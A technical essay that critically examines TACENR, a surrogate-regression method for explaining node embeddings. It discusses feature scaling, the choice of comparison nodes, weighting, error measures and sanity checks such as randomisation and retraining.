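The default structural features are a node's degree, clustering coefficient and number of triangles, the average degree and clustering of its neighbours, and the standard deviation of its personalized PageRank values. Papanikou and Pitoura include the last of these to represent proximity, but it describes one node, not a pair. In the ten-paper graph, L and R have the same value because the two halves of the graph mirror each other, although the hubs are three steps apart. Crediting proximity properly requires a feature of the pair, such as the one that Papanikou and Pitoura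 add in a separate experiment:

$$p_{v,u}=\frac{1}{1+\text{dist}(v,u)}$$

where dist is the shortest-path distance. This closeness is 1/2 for L and L1 and 1/4 for L and R.

### A fit with four comparison nodes

Suppose there are four comparison nodes and two features, closeness and degree gap, the difference between a node's degree and v's.

| Comparison node | Closeness | Degree gap | Similarity to v |
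|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.5 | 4 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.2 | 4 | 0.1 |

A and B are neighbours of v, while C and D are four steps away. The regression fits all four similarities exactly:

$$\text{similarity}=-0.1+2.0\times\text{closeness}-0.05\times\text{gap}$$

The coefficient for closeness is 40 times as large as that for the degree gap, mostly because of their units rather than their relative importance. A change of 1 in closeness is more than three times the difference between a neighbour and a node four steps away, whereas a change of 1 in the gap is a single edge. If we measured closeness in percent, its coefficient would drop to 0.02, smaller than that of the gap. CBIO Mines' *Notebook 1 : Getting familiar with scikit-learn* warns that regression coefficients are difficult to compare directly when features are on very different scales.

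The usual remedy is to multiply each coefficient by its feature's standard deviation, which is 0.15 for closeness and 2 for the gap. The effects are then 0.30 and −0.10, so closeness is three times as important as the gap, rather than 40 times, which is the ratio of the raw coefficients.

TACENR's own features differ even more in scale. The standard deviation of a node's personalized PageRank values is typically a few thousandths, while an average node in the protein network PPI belongs to about 170 triangles. Comparing TACENR's coefficients therefore requires first checking that the code puts the features on a common scale.

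Rescaled effects, however, understate rare features. A word that appears in 1% of the comparison papers has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so even if sharing it raises the similarity by 0.5, its rescaled effect is only 0.05. To explain why one particular neighbour is close, a reader can instead multiply each coefficient by the difference between that neighbour's value and the average. For A, closeness contributes 0.30 and the small degree gap contributes 0.10, which bring the similarity from the average of 0.5 to 0.9. These contributions don't depend on the features' units.

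### Whose features does the surrogate use?

The printed definition of TACENR's feature vector is wrong or ambiguous. It uses the attributes and structural features of v, the node to explain. These stay the same whichever node u is compared with v, so they cannot explain why some nodes are more similar to v than others. The intended features must be either those of u or the differences between u and v.

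For words recorded as present or absent, this makes little difference. If v contains "gene", the difference is 0 for papers with the word and 1 for papers without it, so the coefficient only changes sign.

The two versions can give very different coefficients for degree. Suppose v has degree 4, and comparison nodes with degrees 2, 4 and 6 have similarities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5. A surrogate that uses the nodes' own degrees gives degree a coefficient of 0, because the similarity rises and then falls by the same amount. The degree gaps are 2, 0 and 2, and a surrogate that uses them fits the similarities exactly with a coefficient of −0.2. Using u's own features can therefore miss that v is close to nodes with a similar role. This does not happen if v has the highest or lowest degree in the comparison, since the gap then changes linearly with u's degree. Interpreting a coefficient for degree or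 triangles requires knowing which version the code computes.

### How the comparison nodes affect the explanation

The affinity and divergence sets leave out nodes with middling similarities, which may be the most informative. If each set contained just one node, they would be A and D in the example above. Closeness alone would explain both similarities exactly, and so would the degree gap alone:

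$$-0.43+2.67\times\text{closeness}\qquad\text{or}\qquad 0.9-0.2\times\text{gap}$$

B and C show which feature matters more, because each is favourable on one feature and unfavourable on the other. But this mixture also gives them middling similarities. Larger sets reduce this problem, but nodes in a community often have short distances between them and similar words, so the features can still be hard to separate.

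The ten-paper graph shows how much the fit can depend on one node. After one round of averaging, the four papers most similar to L are L1 to L4, and the four least similar are R, R1, R2 and R3. The table gives the fit for two features, closeness to L and the presence of "gene", with all eight comparison papers and then without L1.

| | All eight papers | Without L1 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of closeness | 3.33 | 1.67 |
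| Coefficient of "gene" | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Rescaled effect of closeness | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Rescaled effect of "gene" | 0.01 | 0.24 |

L1 makes this difference because it is the only neighbour of L without the word "gene". scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* explains that a coefficient describes the relationship between a feature and the target with all other features held constant. L1 allows such a comparison because it is as close to L as L2 is but has a different word. Without L1, every neighbour of L has the word "gene" and every other comparison paper lacks it. The fit can then estimate the effect of closeness only from small differences among the R papers, and it attributes the remainder to "gene".

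Words matter to L's embedding, even though the surrogate assigns most of the weight to closeness when all eight papers are included. This encoder only averages words over linked papers, so changing L2's word would change L's embedding directly. Closeness gets most of the weight because papers close to L have similar words around them, whatever their own word is. The surrogate's coefficients describe how similarity varies among the existing nodes, not what would happen if someone edited the graph.

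In real citation graphs, the features can also outnumber the comparison nodes. The version of Cora in these experiments has 2,485 papers and 1,433 word features, so 10% of the papers gives only about 248 comparison nodes. Many sets of coefficients can then fit the similarities exactly. The linear regression routine that Papanikou and Pitoura use returns the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which favours features with large numerical values.

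For example, the similarities of A and D differ by 0.8. Fitted to these two alone, the routine would attribute 0.796 of this difference to the degree gap and only 0.004 to closeness. If we first standardised both features to the same spread, each would get 0.4. Rescaling the coefficients after the fit would not correct the uneven split, so the features need a common scale beforehand.

Papanikou and Pitoura also tried lasso and ridge regression, which penalise large coefficients. They kept plain regression because its errors were similar and its coefficients are easy to read. But regressions with similar errors can still give different explanations, as the two exact fits to A and D show.

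They also chose the sizes of the two sets by error, testing five divisions from 20% similar nodes and 80% dissimilar to the reverse. Choosing by error favours unequal sets even when they don't improve the explanation. Suppose similar nodes all have a similarity of 0.9 and dissimilar nodes 0.1. A model that always predicts the average has a mean squared error of 0.16 with equal sets, but only 0.10 with a 20/80 division. It would be fairer to compare each error with that of a model that always predicts the average for the same division.

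### The weights bring the axes back in

The weighted cosine similarity that TACENR uses to rank nodes is

$$\cos_w(a,b)=\frac{\sum_k w_k a_k b_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k w_k a_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k w_k b_k^2}}$$

When the encoder has no downstream task, the weight of a dimension is its variance over all nodes. An alternative compares this variance with the variance among v's nearest neighbours, to emphasise dimensions that vary differently near v. For a GNN trained on a task, the weights come from the gradient of its output with respect to the embedding. Another option is the ratio of a dimension's variance between classes to its variance within them.

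The weights affect only which nodes enter the two sets. The regression still predicts ordinary cosine similarity, because Papanikou and Pitoura found that a linear model fitted weighted similarity less well. Choosing nodes by the weighted ranking often reduced the surrogate's error, but it makes the explanation depend on the choice of axes.

Suppose an embedding has two uncorrelated dimensions with variances of 4 and 1. The node to explain is at (1, 1), and two other nodes are at (1, 0) and (0, 1). After a 45-degree rotation, both dimensions have a variance of (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, so the weights become equal.

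| Similarity to (1, 1) | Node at (1, 0) | Node at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cosine | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Variance weights, original axes | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Variance weights, rotated axes | 0.71 | 0.71 |

On the original axes, the node at (1, 0) is more likely than the other to enter the affinity set. After the rotation, both are equally likely to enter it, although the nodes' relative positions haven't changed. Two embeddings with the same relative positions can therefore have different comparison nodes, and so different coefficients. By the earlier rotation argument, training an encoder on dot products may not favor either set of axes.

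Gradient weights have the same problem. If a task model uses only the first of two dimensions, the weights are 1 and 0. If we rotate the embedding by 45 degrees and adjust the task model to match, the predictions stay the same, but both gradient entries have a magnitude of 0.71. Because the weights are now equal, a direction that the task model ignores counts as much as the one it uses.

Variance weights also depend on any normalisation applied before them, and Papanikou and Pitoura do not say which kind they use. Standardising each dimension would give every dimension a variance of 1, so the weights would all be equal and have no effect. The weighted and unweighted versions usually had different errors, so Papanikou and Pitoura presumably did not standardise the dimensions.

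For an embedding with arbitrary axes, the simplest solution is to rank the nodes by ordinary cosine similarity, as the regression target already does. Someone who wants to emphasise directions with high variance can instead use the covariance matrix Σ, which records the variance of each dimension and how each pair of dimensions varies together:

$$\frac{a^\top\Sigma\,b}{\sqrt{a^\top\Sigma\,a}\,\sqrt{b^\top\Sigma\,b}}$$

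When the dimensions are uncorrelated, this gives the same ranking as variance weights. Rotating the axes also rotates Σ, so the similarities and the comparison nodes stay the same.

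## What the experiments on proximity, structure and attributes show

Papanikou and Pitoura tested TACENR on one artificial graph, BA-Shapes, and four real ones: the citation graphs Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, and the protein network PPI. They used five encoders with 64-dimensional embeddings. node2vec and role2vec learned from the edges alone. The three GNNs (GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE) had two layers each and learned without labels, as parts of graph autoencoders. In separate experiments, Papanikou and Pitoura trained the same GNNs to predict labels.

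They explained a random 10% of the nodes, averaged each feature's importance over those nodes and examined the ten features with the highest averages. The results therefore show which features tend to matter in an embedding, but give little information about how much the explanations differ from node to node.

### Houses and backbone in BA-Shapes

BA-Shapes consists of small "houses" attached to a backbone in which a few hubs have many edges and most nodes have few. A house is a square with a triangle on top, so it has one top node, two middle nodes and two bottom nodes. These positions are the known structural roles.

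For backbone nodes, the standard deviation of a node's personalized PageRank values (PageRank spread) dominated with every encoder. For house nodes, local features mattered most. These were degree and triangles with role2vec, and degree, triangles and PageRank spread with node2vec. Degree was also prominent for all three GNNs.

The explanations for top, middle and bottom nodes were very similar, so the importance scores can't show whether an encoder separated the three roles. The similarity need not be a failure, because a top node and a bottom node could each lie close to nodes that share their own degree and triangle count. Both explanations would then list degree and triangles.

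PageRank spread is less familiar than degree, and a simple case shows what it measures. If a restarting walk from a node divided its visits equally among m of the graph's n nodes, the spread would be

$$\sqrt{\frac1n\left(\frac1m-\frac1n\right)}$$

With the 2,485 papers in this version of Cora, that is 0.0063 for m = 10 and 0.0020 for m = 100. The feature is high when a walk stays in a small area around the node and low when the walk scatters widely. This fits Papanikou and Pitoura's interpretation that the feature distinguishes hubs from peripheral nodes in the backbone. They chose the feature to represent proximity, but this distinction concerns the roles of nodes.

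These tiny values also suggest that the code put the features on a common scale. Otherwise PageRank spread could hardly have ranked near the top on Cora, where the regression routine favours features with large values.

### Results on the four real graphs

| Graph | Highest-ranked features | Papanikou and Pitoura's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | Degree, PageRank spread, several words | Linked papers tend to be alike, and the graph is fairly clustered |
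| CiteSeer | Neighbours' average degree and clustering, triangles, clustering coefficient | Papers in clustered surroundings are rare and stand out, while 99% of the word entries are zero |
| PubMed | Neighbours' average degree and clustering, several words, sometimes triangles | Linked papers tend to be alike, and the word records are less sparse |
| PPI | Attributes, triangles, sometimes PageRank spread | With 31 edges and 170 triangles per node on average, local structure distinguishes few nodes |

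The three GNNs gave very similar results within each graph, and Papanikou and Pitoura conclude that the dataset matters more than the architecture.

These interpretations are plausible, but the number of attributes could produce the same pattern. The ranking compares single features, so a large group of words can matter without any one word ranking highly. Suppose 100 uncorrelated words each have a rescaled effect of 0.01 and degree has an effect of 0.05. Degree ranks first, yet the words together affect the similarity twice as much, because the combined effect of uncorrelated features is the square root of their summed squares, here 0.1. This would fit the results, since structure ranked higher on CiteSeer, which has 3,679 words, and attributes ranked higher on PPI, which has far fewer attributes. Comparing the three kinds of information requires a score for each group as a whole.

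### The list of features shapes the answer

Papanikou and Pitoura state in their introduction that proximity dominates node2vec's embeddings, but they report in their results that structural features were more important for node2vec on the real graphs, as they were for role2vec. They call this expected because node2vec's walks capture which nodes occur together, but that describes proximity.

The default feature list may explain the contradiction. Its only proximity feature is PageRank spread, so the surrogate has no measure of the distance between two nodes and can only account for proximity through the other features.

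The ten-paper graph shows how this can happen. If an embedding encodes only the community, L has a similarity of 1 to each L paper and 0 to each R paper. We fit these nine similarities with degree as the only feature. Degree gets a coefficient of −0.18, because the other L papers have 2.25 edges on average and the R papers have 2.6. Degree ranks first in the surrogate, although the embedding contains nothing about degree. We can detect the problem from the fit, since degree explains only 6% of the variance. Adding closeness raises this to 94%.

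Papanikou and Pitoura made the same addition in a separate experiment. On Cora, closeness became one of the most influential features for every encoder, and the surrogates' errors fell slightly. This is the study's most informative result. It means the default ranking for Cora left out one of the features most closely related to similarity. It also fits the introduction's claim much better than the default results do.

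It is less clear why closeness mattered for role2vec, which gives nodes of the same type the same vector wherever they are. One possibility is that distance also carries information about roles. From L, the bridge end R4 is two steps away, the hub R is three, and the ordinary members R1 and R2 are four. Well-connected nodes tend to be close to other nodes, so a surrogate can partly use distance in place of degree.

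On BA-Shapes, adding closeness changed little, even for node2vec. Paths through a network with hubs are usually short, so closeness may not vary enough to be useful. A longer list of features had more effect. It added personalized PageRank between the two nodes, a coordinate from the graph's spectrum, and counts of 4-cycles (four nodes in a ring) and 4-cliques (four nodes that all link to each other). Both counts became important on BA-Shapes, which Papanikou and Pitoura attribute to the houses. However, a house contains a 4-cycle but no 4-clique. If the 4-clique count matters for a house node, it is probably because some backbone nodes belong to 4-cliques, so the count helps identify nodes outside the houses.

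On Cora, the longer list brought no noticeable improvement in error, and closeness stayed near the top. The cycle and clique counts seemed unimportant.

There seems to be no published replication of TACENR's experiments, but other work supports the result for distance. *Topology-induced Operators Reveal Complementary Graph Representations without Training* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 existing embedding methods on eight real graphs, including a version of PPI. In most cases, methods such as node2vec did better on community tasks, and methods such as struc2vec did better on role tasks. If node2vec mainly encoded structure, it should have done better on the role tasks.

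Qin and colleagues also gave nodes random numbers as features and passed these features through the graph along random walks. They show that this is equivalent to an untrained GNN that averages over neighbours. The resulting embeddings separated most members of the karate club's two factions. Averaging can therefore encode proximity even when the attributes are random, which may be why closeness mattered for all three GNNs on Cora.

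### Putting the errors on a scale

Papanikou and Pitoura judge the surrogates by mean squared error, which is hard to interpret without knowing how much the similarities vary. The usual remedy is the share of variance explained:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the similarities}}$$

As scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.r2_score* explains, a model that always predicts the average scores 0, and a worse model scores below 0.

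The study doesn't report the variance, but a simplified case gives an idea of the scale. Suppose 20% of the comparison nodes have one similarity to v and 80% have another, one unit lower. The variance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 1² = 0.16, so predictions with an error of 0.05 would explain about 69% of it. If the two values were only half a unit apart, the variance would be 0.04, and an error of 0.05 would be larger than the error from always predicting the average.

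The table applies this calculation to some of the errors reported for plain regression. The last column shows the most favourable case for two such groups, with similarities of exactly 1 and −1.

| Embedding | Error | Explained if 0.5 apart | Explained if 1 apart | Explained if 2 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| node2vec on Cora | 0.039 | 3% | 76% | 94% |
| GraphSAGE on Cora | 0.070 | below 0 | 56% | 89% |
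| node2vec on PPI | 0.237 | below 0 | below 0 | 63% |
| GCN on PPI | 0.342 | below 0 | below 0 | 47% |
| GAT on PPI | 0.862 | below 0 | below 0 | below 0 |

The surrogates for Cora may well be good, though we can't tell from the errors alone. The surrogate for GAT on PPI is poor whatever the similarities were. Similarities between −1 and 1 have a variance of at most 1, which they reach only when half the values are at each end. With an error of 0.862, the surrogate therefore explains at most about 14% of the variance.

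Another table in the study gives a much lower error for the same encoder and graph, 0.464 with nodes chosen by ordinary cosine similarity and 0.421 with nodes chosen by the weighted version. Papanikou and Pitoura don't explain why the tables differ. Even with an error of 0.421, a surrogate would explain at most 58%. The finding that attributes matter most on PPI therefore comes partly from surrogates that imitate the embedding badly, and it deserves less weight than the findings for Cora.

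A very small error can also be misleading. The surrogate for GraphSAGE trained to predict labels on PPI had an error of 0.0003. If the similar and dissimilar nodes differed by only 0.04 in cosine similarity, the variance would be 0.00026, and the surrogate would be no better than always predicting the average.

### Were the errors measured on new nodes?

Papanikou and Pitoura write that they train the surrogate on the comparison nodes, but they don't mention separate test nodes when describing this step. Separate test nodes matter because a regression with many features can fit its training data perfectly and still predict new nodes poorly.

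The errors do seem to come from new nodes. On the nodes used for fitting, no linear model with the same features, including lasso and ridge, can have a lower squared error than plain regression. But for GAT on PPI, lasso and ridge had errors of 0.698 and 0.696, well below plain regression's 0.862, and for node2vec on the same graph they had errors of 0.194 and 0.195, against 0.237.

The errors reported for Cora are a second clue, because they were between 0.039 and 0.070 when they should have been almost zero. The surrogates had more than 1,400 features and were fitted to about 248 comparison nodes, on which the errors were measured. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) explains that when features outnumber observations, the smallest-coefficient solution generally fits every observation exactly.

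If this inference is right, the errors measure prediction, which makes them more meaningful than they first appear. But the test nodes would presumably still come from the two extremes of similarity, so the errors don't measure how well a surrogate predicts the similarity of an ordinary node.

Some entries also look like copying mistakes. On PubMed, node2vec and GraphSAGE have the same squared and absolute errors with plain regression (0.097 and 0.223), although their lasso errors are very different (0.059 and 0.141). Small differences between these tables are too unreliable to support conclusions.

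### When a lower error means a better explanation

Papanikou and Pitoura got the lowest errors with 80% similar and 20% dissimilar comparison nodes for embeddings trained on labels, and with the reverse for embeddings trained without labels. They argue that labels produce tight clusters, so the surrogate needs many similar nodes to capture the details within a class. Without labels, they argue, similar nodes are nearly alike, so the surrogate learns more from contrast with dissimilar ones.

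Both winning ratios are the most unequal they tried, as expected, since unequal sets tend to produce lower errors. That tendency doesn't determine which of the two wins, so their explanation may account for that part of the result.

The gains from weighting raise a similar problem. The table shows how choosing the comparison nodes by weighted similarity changed the error in some of the experiments.

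| Embedding | Weights | Error before | Error after | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN on Cora, with labels | Gradient | 0.113 | 0.102 | 9% |
| GraphSAGE on Cora, with labels | Gradient | 0.008 | 0.006 | 25% |
| GCN on CiteSeer, with labels | Separation of classes | 0.050 | 0.009 | 82% |
| GCN on PubMed, with labels | Gradient | 0.118 | 0.123 | 0 |
| node2vec on Cora, no labels | Variance | 0.053 | 0.052 | 2% |
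| GCN on Cora, no labels | Variance | 0.073 | 0.066 | 10% |
| GraphSAGE on PPI, no labels | Variance | 0.380 | 0.228 | 40% |

Most of the changes were improvements, and many were statistically significant, though those on BA-Shapes were not. Where weighting increased the error, as it did for GCN on PubMed, the tables list the improvement as 0, which makes the results look more uniform than they were.

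Part of the improvement could arise without any better fit. The regression predicts ordinary cosine similarity, and choosing nodes by that same measure produces the largest possible gap between the average similarities of the two sets, so weighting can only narrow the gap or leave it unchanged. The variance between the sets is proportional to the square of the gap, so narrowing the gap by 5% would cut this variance by 9.75%, about as much as the error fell for GCN on Cora. The surrogate would then explain the same share of the variance as before.

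This is unlikely to account for the largest gains, since an 82% fall would require the gap to shrink by more than half. But some supposedly identical runs also differ widely. For GAT on Cora with labels, the error before weighting is 0.112 in the experiment with gradient weights and 0.222 in the one with class-separation weights. Papanikou and Pitoura compared errors for the same nodes within each experiment, so a gain can still be real, but this variation is far larger than the gains of 9% and 2% from the two kinds of weights.

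### More features than comparison nodes

On Cora, having more features than observations also means that infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the observations perfectly. Hastie and colleagues note that these solutions form a space whose dimension is the number of features minus the number of observations, here 1,439 − 248, or about 1,190. The coefficients can change along any direction in this space without affecting the fit.

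The software chooses the solution with the smallest coefficients by convention, so the choice is not evidence about the encoder. In the simplest case, where the features are uncorrelated and on the same scale, this solution recovers on average only 17% (248/1,439) of each true coefficient and spreads the rest of the effect over other features. It can therefore attribute most of an important word's effect to irrelevant words.

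The difficulty remains even if the surrogate predicts well. Hastie and colleagues show that a regression with more features than observations can predict well, especially when a few underlying factors drive many of the features. Topics in a citation graph could be such factors, so the surrogate might predict similarity from the topic while dividing the credit among the topic's words more or less arbitrarily.

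An experiment by Papanikou and Pitoura shows how much the choice of features can matter. They used HSIC Lasso to select at most 100 features for each surrogate before fitting the regression. This reduced the error for GCN on Cora from 0.066 to 0.007 but raised it for GAT on the same graph from 0.047 to 0.122, although they describe the results of all the models as comparable. There is no reason to expect such different surrogates to assign importance to the same words.

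CiteSeer, with 3,679 words, has the same problem. On PubMed, using 10% of the papers gives almost 2,000 comparison nodes for about 500 features, so a single best fit normally exists. Its coefficients can still be unstable if features are correlated, as scikit-learn's *Linear Models* warns.

### Choosing nodes by the outcome

TACENR selects comparison nodes by their similarity to v, then uses regression to explain that same similarity. Geneticists have studied this kind of selection because sequencing only people with extreme values of a trait saves money.

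Yilmaz and Bull (2011), in *Are quantitative trait-dependent sampling designs cost-effective*, simulated a study that kept only the quarter of people with the highest trait values and the quarter with the lowest. Linear regression coefficients were on average 50% larger than in the whole group, but stayed close to zero for a trait that had no connection with the gene. *How to Enhance the Power to Detect Brain–Behavior Correlations With Limited Resources* reports the same pattern for correlations. Such selection should therefore exaggerate TACENR's real associations more often than it creates false ones.

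It also exaggerates the variance explained. A genetic study of spinal disc degeneration, *Trans-Ethnic Polygenic Analysis Supports Genetic Overlaps of Lumbar Disc Degeneration*, corrects for this with an approximate formula:

$$R^2_{\text{all}}\approx\frac{R^2_{\text{selected}}}{f-(f-1)\,R^2_{\text{selected}}}$$

Here f is the variance among the selected items divided by the variance among all of them. If the similarities to v follow a normal distribution and TACENR takes the top 2% and the bottom 8% (a tenth of the graph, split 20/80), f is about 3.1. A surrogate that explains 69% of the variance among the selected nodes would then explain only about 42% among all nodes.

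If the features also follow normal distributions, selection multiplies all the coefficients by the same factor, here about 1.65. This preserves the order of the features, so their ranking is more reliable than the sizes of the coefficients. But real similarities often form clusters, and most words are either present or absent, so even the order could change. Someone explaining a particular node could check this by adding a random sample of the other nodes to the comparison and refitting the surrogate.

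### Comparisons with other explainers

Papanikou and Pitoura also compared TACENR with four methods that explain predictions: GNNExplainer, COMBINEX, GraphLIME (which fits a simple nonlinear model around a node) and GraphSVX (which uses Shapley values). For this comparison, they explained 200 nodes in GNNs trained on labels and gave TACENR's surrogate only the attributes.

The first test changed a node's attributes in order of their ranking and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. Its score, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), is the average fall over the steps. For example, if the probability starts at 0.9 and goes to 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, the falls are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, and the score is 0.43. If it instead goes to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the score is 0.33, because the most important attributes came later in the ranking.

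All the methods beat a random order on most graphs. The main exception was PPI, especially with GAT, where they beat it only for the first few attributes. TACENR had the highest curve in most cases, often together with GNNExplainer or GraphSVX. Papanikou and Pitoura's abstract calls TACENR's performance comparable to that of existing methods, which fits these results better than their conclusion's claim that it consistently outperforms them.

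COMBINEX often did worse, and the suggested reason is that it divides importance between attributes and edges. It is also at a disadvantage because the test needs a complete ranking, while COMBINEX looks for the smallest change that gives a different prediction. If changing either of two attributes would be enough, it does not need to change both, so an important attribute can receive no credit.

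This test concerns predictions, so it doesn't show whether TACENR explains positions. When an encoder learns from labels, nodes of the same class tend to lie close together, and the attributes that explain similarity may also explain the class. An embedding trained without labels has no such connection. The comparison also leaves out proximity and structure, which are the main reason to use TACENR instead of an attribute explainer.

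In the second test, Papanikou and Pitoura added random attributes to every node (ten on the citation graphs and three on PPI), retrained the GNNs, and counted how many of the random attributes each method selected. TACENR and COMBINEX selected the fewest, often close to none.

But a count near zero is easy to achieve on graphs with many words. Cora has 1,443 attributes, ten of them random, so a blind pick of ten would include 0.07 random ones on average and none about 93% of the time. The test can detect a method that selects noise more often than chance, but it provides little evidence that a method is good at avoiding noise.

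The test is also valid only if the GNN did not use the random attributes. On PPI, GCN's test accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.70 after they were added, so the retrained model may have used them. In that case, a faithful explanation should include some of them, but it would score worse on the test for doing so.

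## Checking an explanation before relying on it

A check on an explanation is useful only if a wrong explanation can fail it, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues. Counting random attributes on Cora was a weak check because even ten attributes chosen blindly would usually pass. The following tests are harder to pass by luck, and they work for explanations that credit words, edges or features such as degree.

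| Test | What it needs | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nothing learned | Random vectors and an untrained encoder | The explanation hardly changes |
| 2. Another seed | Several retrained encoders | The explanation differs from run to run |
| 3. Overlap | A few extra regressions | Most of the explained variance belongs to no single group of features |
| 4. Intervention | The encoder and its input | Changing the credited input has no more effect than changing a random one |
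| 5. Known cause | Artificial data | The method credits the wrong cause |

### 1. Compare with an encoder that has learned nothing

The first check is to shuffle the embeddings among the nodes and explain the result in the usual way. Shuffling keeps every distance in the space but breaks the connection with the graph, so no feature should score highly. Twenty shuffles are enough to show how high the scores get by chance. If the real scores are no higher, they reflect the features or the method and depend little on the embedding. XM's list of important words on PubMed would fail this test. A surrogate's fit should again be measured on new nodes.

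The next check keeps the architecture and the graph but replaces the encoder's weights with random ones. For node2vec, which starts from random vectors, this adds nothing to the shuffle. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this check and another that retrains the model on shuffled labels. For an encoder trained without labels, one option is to retrain it on a graph in which every node keeps its degree but the edges lead to random nodes. Credit for proximity or for particular neighbours should then change.

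Some well-known attribution methods fail a basic check: their explanations barely change when the model's weights are randomised. The best-known cases are guided backpropagation and deconvolution, two ways of making saliency maps. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports the same failure for a method called SplitLRP. Randomising the last three layers of an image classifier produced SplitLRP maps with similarities of about 0.99 and 1.00 to the originals on two measures.

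*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) gives two reasons to be careful with results from randomisation tests. Randomising only the last layers leaves much of the network's activity intact, so even a good explanation should stay somewhat similar. A noisy explanation changes whatever happens to the weights, so it can pass the test without describing the model. It is therefore better to randomise all the layers, and to measure first how much the explanation changes when it is recomputed for the same model and input.

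Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) did the test well in *GNN-VIEW*, using a GNN that forecasts the weather. They randomised all its weights with five different seeds and computed integrated gradients for each version. The trained model's scores correlated less with the random models' scores than the random models' scores did with each other. The correlation between random models is the right baseline because models with the same architecture and input will give somewhat similar explanations whatever their weights. The result also held for 50 randomly chosen forecasts and for 50 of the worst ones.

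An explanation that stays the same for an untrained encoder may still be true. The encoder in the ten-paper examples had no trained weights, yet the edge between L and L1 did bring their embeddings together. It would be wrong to say that the encoder had learned to do this, because any encoder that averages over neighbours would do the same.

Untrained models can also score well on measures of interpretability. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal vectors as combinations of many features, only a few of them active at a time. A language model described each feature, and each description was scored by how well it predicted where the feature was active. In larger models, the scores were often similar whether the weights were trained or random.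 They fell almost to chance when each word's input vector was fresh noise, so much of the readable structure came from the text. Unlike features from trained models, those from random models responded mostly to one or a few words and did not become more complex in later layers.

The gap between a trained model's score and an untrained model's score shows how much training contributed. In *SAEBench* (2025), simple classifiers that read a language model's internal vectors were 94% accurate for a trained model and 84% for a random one. Training accounts for only ten points of the 94%, so the 94% alone overstates the evidence for learned concepts.

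### 2. Retrain with another seed

It helps to run the explainer twice on the same embedding, then retrain the encoder with at least five seeds and explain each new version. Any variation between the first two runs comes from the explainer, and any further variation across the retrained versions comes from training.

Schumacher, Reichelt and Strohmaier measured how much embeddings vary between runs in *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings*. They used five methods, seven real graphs and eleven embedding sizes from 4 to 4,096 dimensions, with 30 runs for almost every combination. They trained more than 150,000 embeddings, about 11,500 of them on real graphs and the rest on artificial graphs of varying size and density.

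They measured the stability of the geometry and of the predictions separately. For geometry, they compared each node's nearest neighbours in two runs. They also found the rotation that best aligned the two embeddings, then measured the cosine similarity of each node's two vectors. For predictions, they trained a classifier on each embedding and counted how often the predictions of two classifiers differed.

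| Method | Same neighbours? | Same overall geometry? | Same predictions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| node2vec | More so with more dimensions | Very similar at most sizes | More so with more dimensions |
| ASNE | More so with more dimensions | Least similar at medium sizes | More so with more dimensions |
| DGI | Often more so with more dimensions, but low on some graphs | Fairly similar, with dips at large sizes | More so with more dimensions |
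| GraphSAGE | Low, with a peak at medium sizes | Often best at medium sizes | Slightly less so at large sizes |
| VERSE | Low, usually best at medium sizes | Best at small sizes | Usually best at medium sizes |

(ASNE learns from edges and attributes, and VERSE learns to reproduce personalized PageRank.)

Retraining can change an item's neighbours even when the overall geometry of the embedding stays stable. On a network of drug interactions, DGI's aligned vectors were very similar at every size, but the overlap between neighbour sets stayed low. An explanation of the broad layout could therefore still hold after retraining when an explanation of one drug's neighbours did not.

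The overlap score divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct nodes across the two sets, so two runs that share six of ten neighbours score 6/14, or 0.43, rather than 0.6.

Accuracy is a poor guide to whether an embedding is stable. In Schumacher and colleagues' tests, it varied very little between runs with the same embedding size, even where neighbours changed a lot. Getting the same accuracy after retraining an encoder is therefore no evidence that old explanations still hold. The most stable embedding size was also often not the most accurate. The study tested one implementation of each method and chose most settings at 128 dimensions, so someone using other software should measure stability again.

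If an explanation doesn't hold across training runs, how much that matters depends on its purpose. An explanation used to debug an embedding already in use can be correct for that embedding and wrong for the next one, in which case it needs to be replaced after every retraining. If the aim is to learn something about the graph, such as why two researchers belong together, a reason that appears in only one run of five is of little use.

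Passing one check is only weak evidence that an explanation is reliable. In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) compared eight explainers for graph neural networks on ten tasks, using about two million explanations. Most explainers gave very consistent results when run twice on the same input, but several widely used ones did poorly when the researchers tested whether the inputs they ranked highest mattered to the model.

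### 3. Measure how much the inputs overlap

When features carry the same information, a surrogate such as TACENR's can divide credit between them in many ways. You can measure how much they overlap by fitting the surrogate with all the features, then refitting it with one group left out at a time, and recording the variance explained on new nodes each time.

The numbers in this example are invented. Together, proximity, structure and attributes explain 70% of the variance in similarity to a node.

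| Group | Explained without it | Unique share | Explained by it alone | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity | 50% | 20 points | 55% | 35 points |
| Structure | 65% | 5 points | 20% | 10 points |
| Attributes | 60% | 10 points | 45% | 25 points |

A group's unique share is the number of points the surrogate loses when that group is removed. The three unique shares add up to 35 points. The other 35 points could belong to more than one group, and they exceed even the largest unique share, which is proximity's.

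Feature groups are often correlated because similar nodes link to each other. If papers mostly cite papers with the same vocabulary, a paper's distance from v and its words largely predict each other. Removing either group from the surrogate then has little effect, because the other supplies most of the same information, and so neither seems to matter much.

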